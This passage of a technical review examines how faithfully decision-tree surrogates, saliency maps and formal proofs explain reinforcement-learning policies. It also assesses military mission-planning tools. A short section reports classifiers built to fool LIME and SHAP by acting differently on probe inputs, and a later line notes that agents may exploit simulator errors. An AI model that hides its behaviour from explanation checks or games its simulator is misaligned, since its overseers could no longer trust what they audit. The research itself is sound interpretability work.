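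Ringer and Tokic suggest that the LunarLander network was overfitted, meaning it had learned details of its training that didn't carry over, and that simplifying it helped. If so, the tree left out the behaviour a safety engineer would want to find. An engineer who studied the tree would expect the lander to score 233, but it would score 149.

Pruning can also raise or lower the return for reasons that have little to do with fidelity. In a version of LunarLander with continuous control, Ringer and Tokic's tree had a return of 237 with 1,024 leaves, 138 with 116 leaves and 206 with 32. Part of this variation is noise, because returns varied widely between episodes. The higher return at 32 leaves is not a good reason to think the tree matched the network more closely than it did at 116.

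A return gap of zero does not guarantee that the two policies match either, because their differences may cancel out or, as in cart-pole, may not affect the reward. For explanation, the return gap is most useful for detecting problems. A large gap of either sign shows that something is wrong, but a small gap is little evidence that the policies match.

### The same actions for different reasons

Even perfect fidelity leaves open why the network acts as it does. Suppose someone tests the drone network on states from human pilots' flights, all of which go straight out from the base on a full battery. On these flights the battery level falls by exactly as much as the distance rises, so b = 1 − d. The network continues until the distance reaches 0.45, when the battery is at 0.55. Two much simpler rules would then have 100% fidelity:

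- **Battery rule:** continue if b > 0.55.
- **Distance rule:** continue if d < 0.45.

The network uses both quantities, so neither rule describes it correctly. More flights of the same kind would never reveal this, but two changes would. If the drone gets a fresh battery at a distance of 0.5, the network makes it continue, while the distance rule would turn it back. If the drone is at a distance of 0.2 with a half-empty battery, the network makes it continue, while the battery rule would turn it back.

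Something similar may have happened in the power-grid study. Dmitruka and Freivalds shuffled the values of one input at a time and measured how much this affected each model. The network depended most on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree depended most on which equipment was connected to which busbar (a junction inside a substation). They describe the tree as approximating the network's choices through a different representation of the grid.

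Operators think about switching in terms of connections, so they may well find the tree easier to audit. But an operator who used the tree to explain the network's action would probably get an explanation based on connections when the network was responding to an overload. Dmitruka and Freivalds also caution that shuffling is hard to interpret when inputs are correlated, as connections and line loads surely are, so the contrast between the tree and the network is tentative.

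Shapley values have trouble with correlated inputs too. The studies of SILVER and ReShap define them by asking what the network would do, on average, if only some of the inputs were known. With two inputs, the credit for the battery is

½ [v(b) − v(nothing)] + ½ [v(b, d) − v(d)]

where v is the network's average output given the inputs in brackets. On the pilots' flights, the battery level reveals the distance exactly. Now suppose that a different network looked only at the distance. Knowing the battery would still be enough to predict its output, so v(b), v(d) and v(b, d) would all be equal. The formula would then give the battery half the credit, although the network ignores it.

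### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The best-known argument against this approach comes from Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which concerns predictions in areas such as criminal justice and medicine, not reinforcement-learning policies. Rudin argues that a surrogate that matched the original model completely would make the original unnecessary, and that any other surrogate must be wrong somewhere. A surrogate that agrees with the original 90% of the time gives a wrong account in a tenth of cases, and since users can't tell which ones, they can't rely on any of its explanations.

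Rudin thinks it matters more that a surrogate can reproduce the predictions almost perfectly and still use different inputs. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race, and alleged that COMPAS did too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, and Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through these correlations. In that case, ProPublica's model would at best summarise the scores without explaining how COMPAS produces them. Rudin proposes calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

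Rudin recommends using a readable model from the start, arguing that simple models are usually about as accurate as complex ones for data with meaningful inputs. A three-rule model based on age and past crimes predicted new arrests as well as COMPAS did. An organisation that keeps a black box alongside a surrogate also has to troubleshoot two models instead of one.

For policy networks, the point about different inputs seems right, and the power grid is probably an example. The dilemma is weaker, because a user who has both models can run them on the current state and see whether they agree, so the tenth of cases where the surrogate is wrong is not entirely hidden. But this check catches only wrong actions, and the surrogate's reason may still be false when the two models agree.

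Rudin's advice to use a readable model from the start suits some tasks better than others. It fits the power-grid case well, since the tree did better than its network. In HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the trees earned only about half as much reward as the networks, even with up to 1,024 leaves. Training a tree directly might narrow the difference, but Rudin's evidence that simple models perform almost as well comes from tables of meaningful data, not from controlling a robot's joints.

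### Explanations that can be fooled

Some surrogates explain only one decision at a time. LIME and SHAP, two popular examples, make altered copies of an input, run the model on them, and fit a simple formula to its outputs. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a classifier can decide purely by race on real cases and still get harmless-looking explanations, because it behaves differently on the altered copies, which don't resemble real data. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence.

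The experiment used classifiers built to deceive, so it doesn't show that explanations of ordinary policy networks are usually false. But the same weakness can affect ordinary networks, because an explanation describes the model only on the inputs that the method tried. If those inputs are unlike the ones the model receives in use, the explanation can be accurate on the inputs tried but misdescribe how the model behaves in use.

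### Testing saliency maps

Saliency maps are the popular kind of explanation that has been tested most thoroughly by intervention so far. A saliency map is a heat map laid over the agent's screen that highlights the areas where a small change, such as blurring, most affects the network's output. People use these maps, like surrogates, to explain why an agent acted, although a map can't choose actions and so isn't a surrogate itself.

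Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, first reviewed what researchers had inferred from saliency maps. They found 46 claims in 11 papers about Atari agents. Forty of these offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further evidence. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

They then tested three explanations by changing the state of the game itself. Moving an object inside the game produces a normal screen, whereas blurring part of the screen can create an image that the game would never show, and it is unclear what a network's response to such an image means.

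The best-known explanation concerns Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Agents often clear a narrow tunnel through the wall, and saliency maps highlight the area around it, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the tunnel moves. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways and found that the highlight grew weaker to the left and stronger to the right. Moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the pattern. The agent may respond to tunnels in familiar places, but the claim that it aims at tunnels in general is wrong.

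The other tests used Amidar, a maze game in which the player avoids enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it repeatedly or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes affected the reward over time, and random or repeatedly reset scores clearly harmed play, but the saliency maps looked much the same. The maps correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, but they didn't show how the agent used it or which changes would harm play.

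The last explanation was that the agent watches enemies more closely as they approach. Over 1,000 frames, there was little sign of this for four of the five enemies. For the fifth, saliency was somewhat higher at short distances, with a correlation of −0.28. When Atrey and colleagues moved that enemy nearer or farther, the correlation was only −0.03. A researcher who had only watched the game might have wrongly concluded from the first correlation that the agent watches this enemy more closely as it approaches.

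Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but can't establish them. This seems fair, although they tested only one type of agent in two games. Saliency maps have still exposed real faults. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how Greydanus and colleagues added a hint, correlated with the best action, to an agent's input. The agent played well, but the maps revealed that it was relying on the hint. In Ms. Pac-Man, maps suggested that an agent kept running into ghosts because it wasn't attending to them. The same survey notes that saliency maps cover only the current state, so even improved maps couldn't show an agent's plan or goal. For example, a route stored in the Sokoban network's memory would not appear on a saliency map of the board.

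Later researchers have tried to make the method more rigorous. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) applied two automatic checks. One tests whether a map depends on what the network has learned, since a map that barely depends on this can't explain the network's behaviour. The other measures whether the pixels the map ranks highest influence the agent's decision. Both checks are necessary, but they test the map only against the network's response to pixels and don't test a claim such as "it aims at tunnels".

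*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) instead generates a complete, realistic game screen on which the agent would act differently. This is closer to answering "why not the other action?", though a generated screen may still show a situation that can't arise in the game. Atrey and colleagues complained that researchers rarely check their interpretations by experiment, and the habit seems to have persisted, since *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeats the complaint.

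### Tests that would reveal more

Researchers could test surrogates in the way that Atrey and colleagues tested saliency maps. They would take a state s, make a deliberate change to it, and run both models on the changed state s′:

fidelity under intervention = probability that π̂(s′) = π(s′)

Many changes will alter neither the network's action nor the surrogate's. These cases count as agreement, but we learn little from them, so it would help to report separately the cases in which the network's action switches. For the drone at a distance of 0.3, lowering the battery from 0.5 to 0.25 makes both the network and the surrogate turn back. Lowering it only to 0.35 makes the network turn back while the surrogate continues. Testing a series of battery levels shows where each model switches, which here is 0.4 for the network and 0.3 for the surrogate. For a planner who wants to know how much battery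 is enough, these two thresholds are more useful than the overall fidelity.

The changes have to separate quantities that normally vary together. An engineer can't set the load on a power line while keeping everything else fixed, because the load depends on the grid's connections and on supply and demand. But the engineer can raise demand while leaving the connections unchanged. If the network changes its action as the lines become more heavily loaded and the tree doesn't, the tree's explanation of the action is wrong. Dmitruka and Freivalds warn that rules based on connections may fail when electrical conditions change, and this experiment would show how far demand can rise before they do.

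Fidelity should also be measured on more than one distribution of states, including the states the surrogate reaches when it is in control and unfamiliar states where the network may fail. Detecting rare disagreements takes large samples. If a surrogate matches the network in all of N independent states, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 3/N, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 matches in a row, and the result holds only for the distribution the states came from.

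Changing a network's inputs shows what its choices depend on, which is enough for a planner, but not how the network computes those choices. For example, changing inputs could not distinguish the drone network from its shorter rule, because the two always choose the same action. An engineer who wants to edit the network would have to intervene on its internal parts, as in the Sokoban experiments.

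## Proving properties of the surrogate

Unlike sampling states, a proof can rule out rare failures, because it covers every state in a stated set. Bastani and colleagues extracted trees mainly because proofs about large networks are hard to obtain. But anyone who keeps using the network has to check separately whether a result proved for the tree also holds for the network.

### Boxes and inequalities

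An ordinary decision tree tests one input at a time, so the states that reach a given leaf form a box, with a range for each input. The tree chooses the same action everywhere in the box. If the environment responds linearly to that action, the statement "some state in this box leads to an unsafe state" can be written as a short list of linear inequalities. A solver can then determine whether any state satisfies them all.

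The drone surrogate from the previous section continues if d ≤ 0.4 and b > 0.3, and otherwise returns. Suppose that each further step of the mission takes the drone 0.05 farther from base and uses 0.05 of battery, that flying home uses as much battery as the distance covered, and that the drone is safe while b is at least d. Returning leaves b − d unchanged, so only the "continue" leaf can cause trouble. It does if some state satisfies

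d ≤ 0.4, b > 0.3, b ≥ d and b − 0.05 < d + 0.05

The state d = 0.3, b = 0.35 satisfies all four, so it is a counterexample. Raising the battery threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 removes every counterexample, because d ≤ 0.4 and b > 0.5 imply b > d + 0.1. The proof then covers flights of any length, since every step that starts in a safe state also ends in one. A property that each step preserves is called an inductive invariant.

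The same method works in principle for a ReLU network, but the network usually has far more linear regions than a tree has boxes, and their borders are slanted. A tree with 31 nodes has only 16 boxes. Trees still get harder to check over many steps, because the states that leave one box can spread over several others.

### A proof for toy Pong

Bastani and colleagues had no model of how Atari Pong moves from one frame to the next, so they couldn't prove anything about whole games. Instead, they built a toy version in which a ball bounces without friction around a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, with a wall in place of the opponent and a paddle 8 units long at the bottom. VIPER extracted a 31-node tree that kept the ball in play for the full 250 steps in all 50 test games.

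To prove that the tree never loses, they needed an argument that covers games of unlimited length:

1. The ball travels in straight lines and bounces off flat surfaces. With the tree in control, the next state is therefore a linear function of the current one within each of a finite number of regions.
2. The invariant is that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always comes back to the upper half. If this holds once, it holds again from the new position, and so on for ever.
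3. They assume a vertical speed of at least 1. The trip down and back up then takes at most 2 × 20 / 1 = 40 steps, so a check of 40 steps is enough.
4. They write out the 40 steps as linear constraints, add the condition that the ball starts in the upper half and never returns there, and ask a solver called Z3 for a solution. If there is none, the invariant holds.

Z3 found a solution. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle oscillates and can miss it, which the 50 perfect games had not revealed. Bastani and colleagues found that either of two repairs was enough. They could add a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the region where it went wrong, or lengthen the paddle from 8 units to 9. With either repair, Z3 proved in just under five seconds that the tree never loses.

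Lengthening the paddle changes the game, not the policy, so it helps only a designer who controls the equipment. The extra test changes the tree but leaves the network as it was. The original network didn't have this fault, and Bastani and colleagues say they have no way of knowing whether it has others.

### Ten steps of cart-pole

Their cart-pole proof is weaker than the one for toy Pong. The policy is a tree with a single test, and it has to move the cart to the right without letting the pole fall, from any start in which all four state variables are within 0.05 of zero. Z3 proved this in 1.5 seconds, but only for the first ten steps of a 200-step episode, and with a linear approximation in place of the true dynamics. The approximation is good while the pole is nearly upright. The ten-step limit matters more because, without an invariant like the one in toy Pong, the proof does not cover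 later steps.

A policy that passes the ten-step check can still fail later, as König, Marton and colleagues (2026) found in *VESPA*. They trained new trees with VIPER on the standard cart-pole task and selected three with nearly perfect returns, along with three policies trained directly as trees. All six passed the ten-step check. They could not prove any of the six safe for 200 steps, and for one the proof reached only step 27. For two of the VIPER trees, they found actual episodes that failed before step 200. One of these trees failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starts, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have had about a 0.01% chance of exposing the failure.

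The verifier begins with the box of starting states and cuts it along the tree's thresholds. It moves each piece forward one step under the action the tree assigns to it, encloses the result in a new box, and repeats. The enclosing boxes are slightly too large, so a "safe" verdict is a proof, but an "unsafe" verdict may be a false alarm. The number of boxes keeps growing, and most of the cart-pole runs ended when the computer ran out of memory.

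König and colleagues also use the failures for training. They trace each one back several steps and start half of the new training episodes from there. In cart-pole, this raised the average number of proven steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7, compared with at least 85.2 for the same procedure without the counterexamples. However, the average return fell from 496 to 423. In the car-in-a-valley task, 53 of 60 runs ended with a tree that provably reaches the goal within 200 steps from every starting position, compared with 46 without the counterexamples.

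These trees don't imitate a network. Applying the same procedure to a distilled tree could make it safer, but the tree would become less useful as a description of its network, because the extra training doesn't depend on what the network does.

### Drones that exchange messages

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* extends the approach to a team. Five simulated drones on a 20 by 20 grid have 200 steps to capture three stationary targets, and at each step a drone can send one of 128 messages to others within range. The method has four stages:

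1. **Features.** Trees that use only the 14 raw observations reach a fidelity of 78.2%. The study therefore defines 50 features: 15 about space, 20 about messages and 15 about the task.
2. **Distillation.** CART fits a tree for each drone to 100,000 state-action pairs from 1,000 episodes. The trees, with about 1,800 tests each at depth 15, reach a fidelity of 97.9% on held-out data.
3. **Translation.** A program turns the trees into a model for PRISM, a tool that calculates the probability of events in a random process. Starting positions are random. At each leaf, the model usually takes the tree's action but sometimes a random other one, depending on how often that leaf matched the network.
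4. **Checking.** Five drones have too many joint states to check together, so PRISM checks them in pairs. Adding up the collision probabilities of the ten pairs gives an upper limit for the team, provided that the figure for each pair is right. Statistics from another 1,000 episodes stand in for the behaviour of the other drones.

The study checks 18 properties and reports that 16 hold, including all five safety properties. The table shows the two that failed and some of the others. The last column comes from 10,000 simulated episodes with the original networks in control.

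| Property | Requirement | Tree model | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two drones collide | At most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | At most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones always keep their distance | At least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| The team reaches a deadlock | At most 2% | 0.8% | – |
| Drones always stay connected | At least 90% | 94.3% | – |
| The team captures at least one target | At least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
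| The team captures all targets in 200 steps | At least 50% | 43.8% (fails) | 48.2% |
| Drones take on different roles | At least 75% | 68.8% (fails) | – |

One of the 16 passes is doubtful. The study counts "captures at least three targets" as satisfied, with a required probability of 70%, but gives the probability of capturing all the targets as 43.8%. There are only three targets and both properties cover the same 200 steps, so as defined they describe the same event.

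The collision figure is also less reliable than it looks, because it depends on the statistics that stand in for the other drones. The study estimates that these could put each pair's probability off by up to 0.08 percentage points. Over ten pairs, the error could reach 0.8 points, which would raise the total from 0.3% to 1.1%, above the limit. For seven drones, the study calculates a worst-case error of 1.68 points, which contradicts its claim that the total stays well below 1%.

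### When a proof carries over to the network

The drone study offers a general bound for moving from tree to network. If a tree disagrees with its network in a share ε of states and an episode has H steps, then

probability of failure with the network ≤ probability of failure with the tree + H × ε

The reasoning is that the policy and its surrogate can behave differently only after they disagree, which they have H chances to do. With a fidelity of 97.9%, the bound on the collision probability is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. Since no probability exceeds 1, the bound is uninformative, as the study acknowledges. Guaranteeing a collision rate below 1% would require a disagreement rate under 0.0035%.

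The study therefore relies on the simulations. Their results differ from the tree model's by at most 0.6 points on the safety properties tested and by up to 4.4 points on the others. The study describes the safety differences as within their 95% intervals, but its table lists a difference of 0.6 points with an interval of ±0.29, so the networks and the trees do behave slightly differently. More importantly, the simulations alone show that the networks collide in about 0.2% of episodes, so the proof adds little to what we know about the networks. The proof and the simulations also both assume random starting positions, and drones that start close together could collide more often.

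Proving that a surrogate is safe or unsafe does not by itself prove the same of the network. The drone surrogate with a battery threshold of 0.3 is unsafe, but the network it describes is safe because the network continues only if b is above d + 0.1. The surrogate with a threshold of 0.5 is safe, and would remain so even if a fault made the network continue at d = 0.5 and b = 0.55, where one more step would leave the drone too little battery to get home.

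A proof about the surrogate also holds for the network where someone has shown that the two policies agree. When the agent chooses its actions from a list, this means checking, for each leaf, whether the network ever chooses a different action in that leaf's box. If it never does so in any box the agent can reach, the two policies are identical there, and any property proved for the surrogate also holds for the network.

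For continuous actions, it is enough to bound the difference. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of problems of this kind about a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The surrogate consists of linear formulas, each with its own region and margin of error, and the question for each region is whether

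formula(x) + lower margin ≤ network(x) ≤ formula(x) + upper margin

for every input x in it. Nine tools settled all 60 questions, proving 59 and finding a counterexample to one. Where the inequality holds, an engineer can treat the margin as a disturbance and prove that the surrogate is safe whatever the disturbance does within those limits. That proof covers the network as well. In the region with the counterexample, the engineer would have to widen the margin or divide the region and try again. (The network steers by camera images, and a second network generates them in these tests, so the result doesn't extend to images that the generator can't produce.)

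### Replacing the network or verifying it directly

The simplest way to benefit from a proof about a tree is to put the tree in control, as Bastani and colleagues intended. The proof then applies to the policy in use, as far as the model of the environment is accurate. However, the tree may perform worse than the network, and the loss can be large, as it was in HalfCheetah. Keeping the network in control and using the tree only to describe it avoids this loss, but then the proof guarantees nothing about the agent's behaviour unless someone also bounds the difference between the tree and the network. If that requires a network verifier anyway, it may be easier to verify the safety property on the network directly.

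Verifying a neural network directly was hardly practical in 2018. Bastani and colleagues measured how far the inputs in Atari Pong could change without changing the chosen action. This took under three seconds per state for their decision tree. For a network with the same inputs, a leading verifier called Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for each of four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

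Network verifiers have since become much faster. Most of the leading ones calculate bounds on the network's outputs over a whole box of inputs. If the bounds are too loose to give an answer, they divide the box, or treat the "on" and "off" cases of a ReLU unit separately, and try again. At the 2026 competition, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. These included all 186 about ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks with 300 hidden units each that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Some of these problems originally took days, and the time limit is now 116 seconds. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The verifiers also have bugs. Ladner and colleagues count 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the tool in fourth place and one from the winner.

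Most of these problems concern a network's response to one input at a time. Proving that an agent stays safe over a whole episode is harder, because the verifier has to track the network and its environment together through every step, and small errors in the bounds build up. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, tested their verifier, CLIPPER, on 12 standard problems with 2 to 12 state variables and 10 to 50 steps. In four of the problems, the required property is false. CLIPPER proved six of the other eight, taking from half a second to about 14 minutes. None of the six tools compared could prove the remaining two, which involve a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft. Akinwande and colleagues call scalability "the central obstacle".

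The need for a proof is therefore no longer a strong reason to extract a tree from a small controller. Trees still have an advantage if people also have to read the policy, or if the network is too large to verify over many steps. Another option is a shield, a separate component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions while the agent runs. A shield works with any network, but it has to stay in place permanently, and someone has to prove the shield itself safe.

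## Claims and evidence in mission planning

Planning staff usually have one situation to consider and limited time to choose a plan. An explanation of what a trained agent would do in that situation, and what its choice depends on, is more useful to them than a proof about every possible state. Several companies and military laboratories have built or proposed tools to give such explanations. They describe many aims for these tools but report few measurements. Only one of the systems, a tree that maps an agent's next few steps, has a reported figure for any of the three standards (fidelity, return gap and causal faithfulness).

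### From a trained agent to a plan

A staff could work with an agent in four steps:

1. Set up the situation in a simulator and let the agent play it many times. Each run leaves a trace, which is a record of what the agent did and what happened next.
2. Group similar traces, and treat each group as a candidate course of action.
3. Ask what makes a promising candidate work and when it would fail.
4. Change the plan or the assumptions, and run the simulation again.

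Suppose an agent plans relief deliveries to towns cut off by a flood, and in 70 of 100 runs it sends the trucks over a northern bridge. A planner who wants to know what the agent would do once the trucks have crossed can use a high-fidelity surrogate to predict it. If the planner asks why the agent chose the bridge, the answer has to be causally faithful to the network. Why the plan works depends on the simulated roads and water as well as on the agent. For example, the plan might work because the northern road is the only one that stays dry, even though the agent chose that road because it was usually the shortest in training.

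Planning staff with access to both the network and the simulator can settle some of this without a surrogate. They can close the bridge in the simulator, rerun the agent and see what changes. The result shows what the network itself does, though the simulator may still be wrong about the real flood. But a realistic scenario has hundreds of conditions the staff could change, and a good explanation would help them decide which to try.

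### A tree of the agent's next steps

*Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (Mern, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022) presents a surrogate designed for people who must approve or carry out an agent's actions. Each node in a local surrogate tree is an action, and each level is one step further into the future, whereas an ordinary decision tree gives only the next action. The surrogate tree covers only states that the agent could reach from the present one. LIME, by contrast, fits its formula to altered copies of the present state, many of which the agent may never encounter.

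Building the tree takes the trained network and a simulator:

1. Make a large number of copies of the present state. The network's action in that state becomes the root.
2. Advance every copy by one step with that action. Chance events make the copies diverge.
3. Run the network on each copy and group the copies by the action it prefers. The most common actions become branches.
4. Move each leftover copy to the branch whose action is closest in value to the one the network prefers.
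5. Repeat from each branch until the episode ends, the tree reaches its maximum depth, or too few copies remain.

The cost of moving a copy in state s to a branch with action a is

cost = max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)

where the maximum is over all the actions a′. The algorithm starts with one branch and adds more until the moves cost less than a set tolerance or the number of branches reaches its limit.

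Suppose the network chooses cities for a vaccination campaign. After the first action, city B has the highest Q-value in 1,300 of 2,000 copies, city C in 600 and city D in 100. If the tree is limited to two branches, they go to B and C, and the 100 copies that favoured D have to be moved. In one of these copies, the Q-values are −150 for D, −151 for B and −156 for C, so moving it to B lowers the Q-value by 1, compared with 6 for C. If all 100 copies go to B, the tree gives B a probability of 70% and C 30%.

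On its own, the network would depart from this tree 5% of the time at this step alone. The copies that moved to B also continue as if the agent had chosen B, so part of the tree below B follows from an action the network would not have chosen.

### Ordering a vaccination campaign

The main example in the study by Mern and colleagues is a task of this kind. An agent with eight possible actions decides where to start vaccination programmes during an epidemic, one city at a time, and stops after five. The disease spreads within cities and between them, faster where there is more traffic. At the start, a quarter of the people in one city are infected, and up to a tenth in each of the others. The score penalises infections and deaths, so it is negative, and closer to zero is better.

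The network, a type of DQN, averaged −149.8 over 100 episodes. Trees built from 100 random starting states, with 2,000 copies each, averaged −152.2, which is 1.6% worse. A LIME surrogate averaged −184.2, which is 23.0% worse than the network. The difference between the trees and the network is small but probably real, since it is about 2.4 times its standard error if the episodes are independent.

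These figures are return gaps, and the trees achieved theirs with the network's help. When a tree controls the agent, the network still makes every decision after the first, and the tree only restricts it to the branches below the previous action. The network can therefore respond to the exact state, whereas someone reading the printed tree sees only the branches and their probabilities. The LIME surrogate presumably selected actions without the network, so the comparison favours the trees.

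Mern and colleagues describe the trees as faithful to the network but don't report how often the two agree. They could measure this by letting the network run freely from the same starting states and counting the runs that stay on the tree to the end. If the network left the tree 5% of the time at each of the four choices after the root, only about 81% of runs would stay on it. The difference in return between the tree and the network could still be small, because starting with one city instead of another may make little difference to the epidemic. A test should also check that a branch marked 30% occurs in about 30% of runs.

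The trees give the least detail about unlikely developments. A branch with fewer than 250 of the 2,000 copies doesn't grow any further, so a development with a one-in-ten chance gets a node, but the tree doesn't show what could happen next. Planning staffs write contingency plans for these cases. Using more copies would help but would require more simulation.

Each node also stores examples of the states that lead to it. From the averages of these states, Mern and colleagues infer that the policy doesn't start with the most heavily infected cities. They say it favours cities with more susceptible people, which gives the vaccine time to protect more of them. The tree shows the order of cities, but the reason for that order is an interpretation. At the start of an episode, everyone who isn't infected is susceptible, so the cities with the largest susceptible share also have the smallest infected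 share. A policy that simply avoided infected cities could make the same first choice. Starting some episodes with people who have already recovered would let the two shares vary separately, so the network's choices would show which one matters.

### When a smaller loss means a shorter tree

Mern and colleagues also tested their method on a small grid, where an agent has to reach a goal and avoid traps. The original policy came from an exact calculation, not a neural network. A tree controlled the agent until one of its branches ended, and the original policy then finished the episode.

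The trees lost 4.4% of the return when moves went as intended 90% of the time. They lost nothing when moves always went as intended, because there was only one future to represent. A looser tolerance in step 4 should make a tree cruder, but the loss fell from 4.4% to 3.1%. The difference is within the noise, but a likely reason is that branches ended after 3.1 steps on average instead of 4.2, so the original policy took over sooner. A tree can therefore lose less of the return because it predicts fewer steps.

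One benefit of letting the tree restrict the agent is that staff who approve the tree know every sequence of actions the agent might take before it reaches the end of a branch. They still cannot be sure of the results, because events may take a course that none of the simulated copies took, which could leave the agent with only poor branches.

The method can also summarize the policy of an agent that can't see the whole situation. In a simulated computer network, the agent has to keep an attacker away from a data server and learns about intrusions only from unreliable alerts. The tree shows that the agent usually keeps scanning the same part of the network, and cleans a workstation only after detecting malware. An analyst could understand this quickly, but the main paper gives no score for the tree, so the example shows only that the method can produce a readable summary.

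### Writing the structure before training

*Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* uses a tree to describe a finished policy. Harradon, Golan and colleagues (2024) instead make part of the policy readable before training starts, using a method they call neural program policies. They work with Charles River Analytics, a US research company, and describe the method in *AI-Driven Course of Action Generation Using Neuro-symbolic Methods*.

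A person first writes a program in a small language whose actions and observations a planner can understand. The program leaves some choices open, and reinforcement learning trains neural networks to make them. A much simplified program for the relief agent might be "pick a town, pick a route, send the trucks until they arrive, and repeat", with neural networks choosing the town and route.

This structure also makes learning easier. If the agent had to steer 20 trucks separately, with four directions for each, it would face 4²⁰, or about a trillion, joint actions at every step. With five towns and three routes, it has 15 options.

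Harradon and colleagues tested the method on standard control tasks and on a version of the strategy game StarCraft II modified to include sea and undersea operations and new support functions. They report that the agents generated plans spanning several domains, such as land and sea, and that the method makes the traces interpretable.

The program makes the traces readable. It only allows the agent to pick a town and then a route, so no fidelity test is needed to show that the agent did so. This is an advantage over programs that researchers extract afterwards, such as the racing programs that Verma and colleagues found with a network's help. But the network that picks the route is as hard to read as any other, and the trace records which route it picked but not why. Citing the traces as evidence that the agent discovered the idea of a route would also be circular, because a person wrote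 that idea into the program.

Grouping similar traces wouldn't explain the agent's choices either, because two plans can look alike even if the agent chose them in response to different conditions. To find out which conditions lead the agent to one kind of plan rather than another, a staff would have to change them one at a time and see when the plan changes. An experienced planner can judge whether a plan makes sense, but a sensible plan can come from a policy that relies on a quirk of the game.

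In this work, "surrogate" means a simulator surrogate, a fast learned model of the game. It runs about 10,000 times faster than real time, so a one-hour scenario takes about a third of a second and a thousand runs take six minutes. This speed helps a staff generate plans, but it is not evidence that an explanation matches the policy. Even a small error in the model can matter, because an agent trained to score highly may learn to exploit it. A staff should therefore rerun any promising plan in the full simulation.

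The paper's abstract covers the agents' performance but does not mention any test of an explanation's fidelity or causal faithfulness, or any difference in return between a network and its surrogate. Separately, Charles River Analytics has a $9.9 million contract from DARPA, the US defence research agency, to develop neuro-symbolic planning aids, which combine neural networks with explicit rules or programs. The contract followed a $4 million first phase that the company describes as a success.

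### Tools known mainly from their makers' descriptions

Charles River Analytics has described three tools for explaining agents to military users. DISCERN, for which the company received $140,000 from the US Navy, uses neural program policies. EXTRA and RELAX concern mission planning and operations more directly. Kitware, a software company working with Penn State University, makes MIXTAPE, which combines training, analysis and replay for teams of agents. The table gives the makers' own claims.

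| Tool | Sponsor | What the tool is meant to explain | Tests the maker reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISCERN | US Navy | The higher-level objectives behind an agent's moves, with a measure of confidence | None |
| EXTRA | US Navy, for Navy and Marine Corps planning | An agent's decisions, in terms that people understand, with the terrain and the mission as context | None; StarCraft II minigames serve as demonstrations |
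| RELAX | US Air Force | The features critical to a decision and the future states the agent anticipates | "Several human subject studies", without results |
| MIXTAPE | US Army | Trade-offs between goals, critical decision points and coordination within a team | User studies are part of the plan, without results |

None of these descriptions gives a figure for fidelity, return gap or causal faithfulness. The account of EXTRA mostly describes what the team "will" build. *Demonstration of an Explainable AI System Performing Human-Machine Teaming* (Moody, Druce and Niehaus, 2022), a published paper from the same company, presents an explainable agent that works alongside people in a strategy game, but demonstrating teamwork does not test whether the explanations match the network.

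DISCERN would be easier to test than most methods for explaining agents, because its agents have a built-in hierarchy. A researcher could record the objective that the agent's upper level selected and compare it with the one DISCERN infers. The researcher could use the same records to check whether the confidence measure is reliable, for example whether inferences with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

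RELAX has the most ambitious design. Its developers are building an "explanation dictionary" of concepts that operators understand, using causal model learning to relate these concepts to the agent's internal decision-making. If the dictionary contained "the bridge is unsafe", they could show that this concept guides the agent only by changing the matching network activity and correctly predicting the new route, as Bush and colleagues did with box routes in Sokoban.

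Displaying an agent's anticipated future states raises a similar problem. Some networks store future moves, as the Sokoban player does, but a developer can also produce the display with a separate model that forecasts the agent's behaviour. That forecast might be accurate and useful even if the agent's own network does not represent those future states.

### What MIXTAPE's charts can show

Reward decomposition, one of the methods Kitware describes, splits the agent's total reward into its parts. If the relief agent earns one point for each town it supplies and loses half a point for each damaged truck, a northern plan that supplies five towns and damages two trucks scores 4, as does a southern plan that supplies four towns and damages none. The decomposition reveals a trade-off between supplying towns and protecting trucks that a commander would want to see but that is hidden in the total.

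MIXTAPE tracks these parts of the reward over an episode, so its charts show what the agent's behaviour earned but not why the agent chose it. If all the trucks on a dangerous road happen to get through undamaged, the chart shows no loss from damage, however much weight the network gave to the risk. Explaining the choice would require the network's expected reward for each goal under each alternative, and a check that changing those expectations changes the action.

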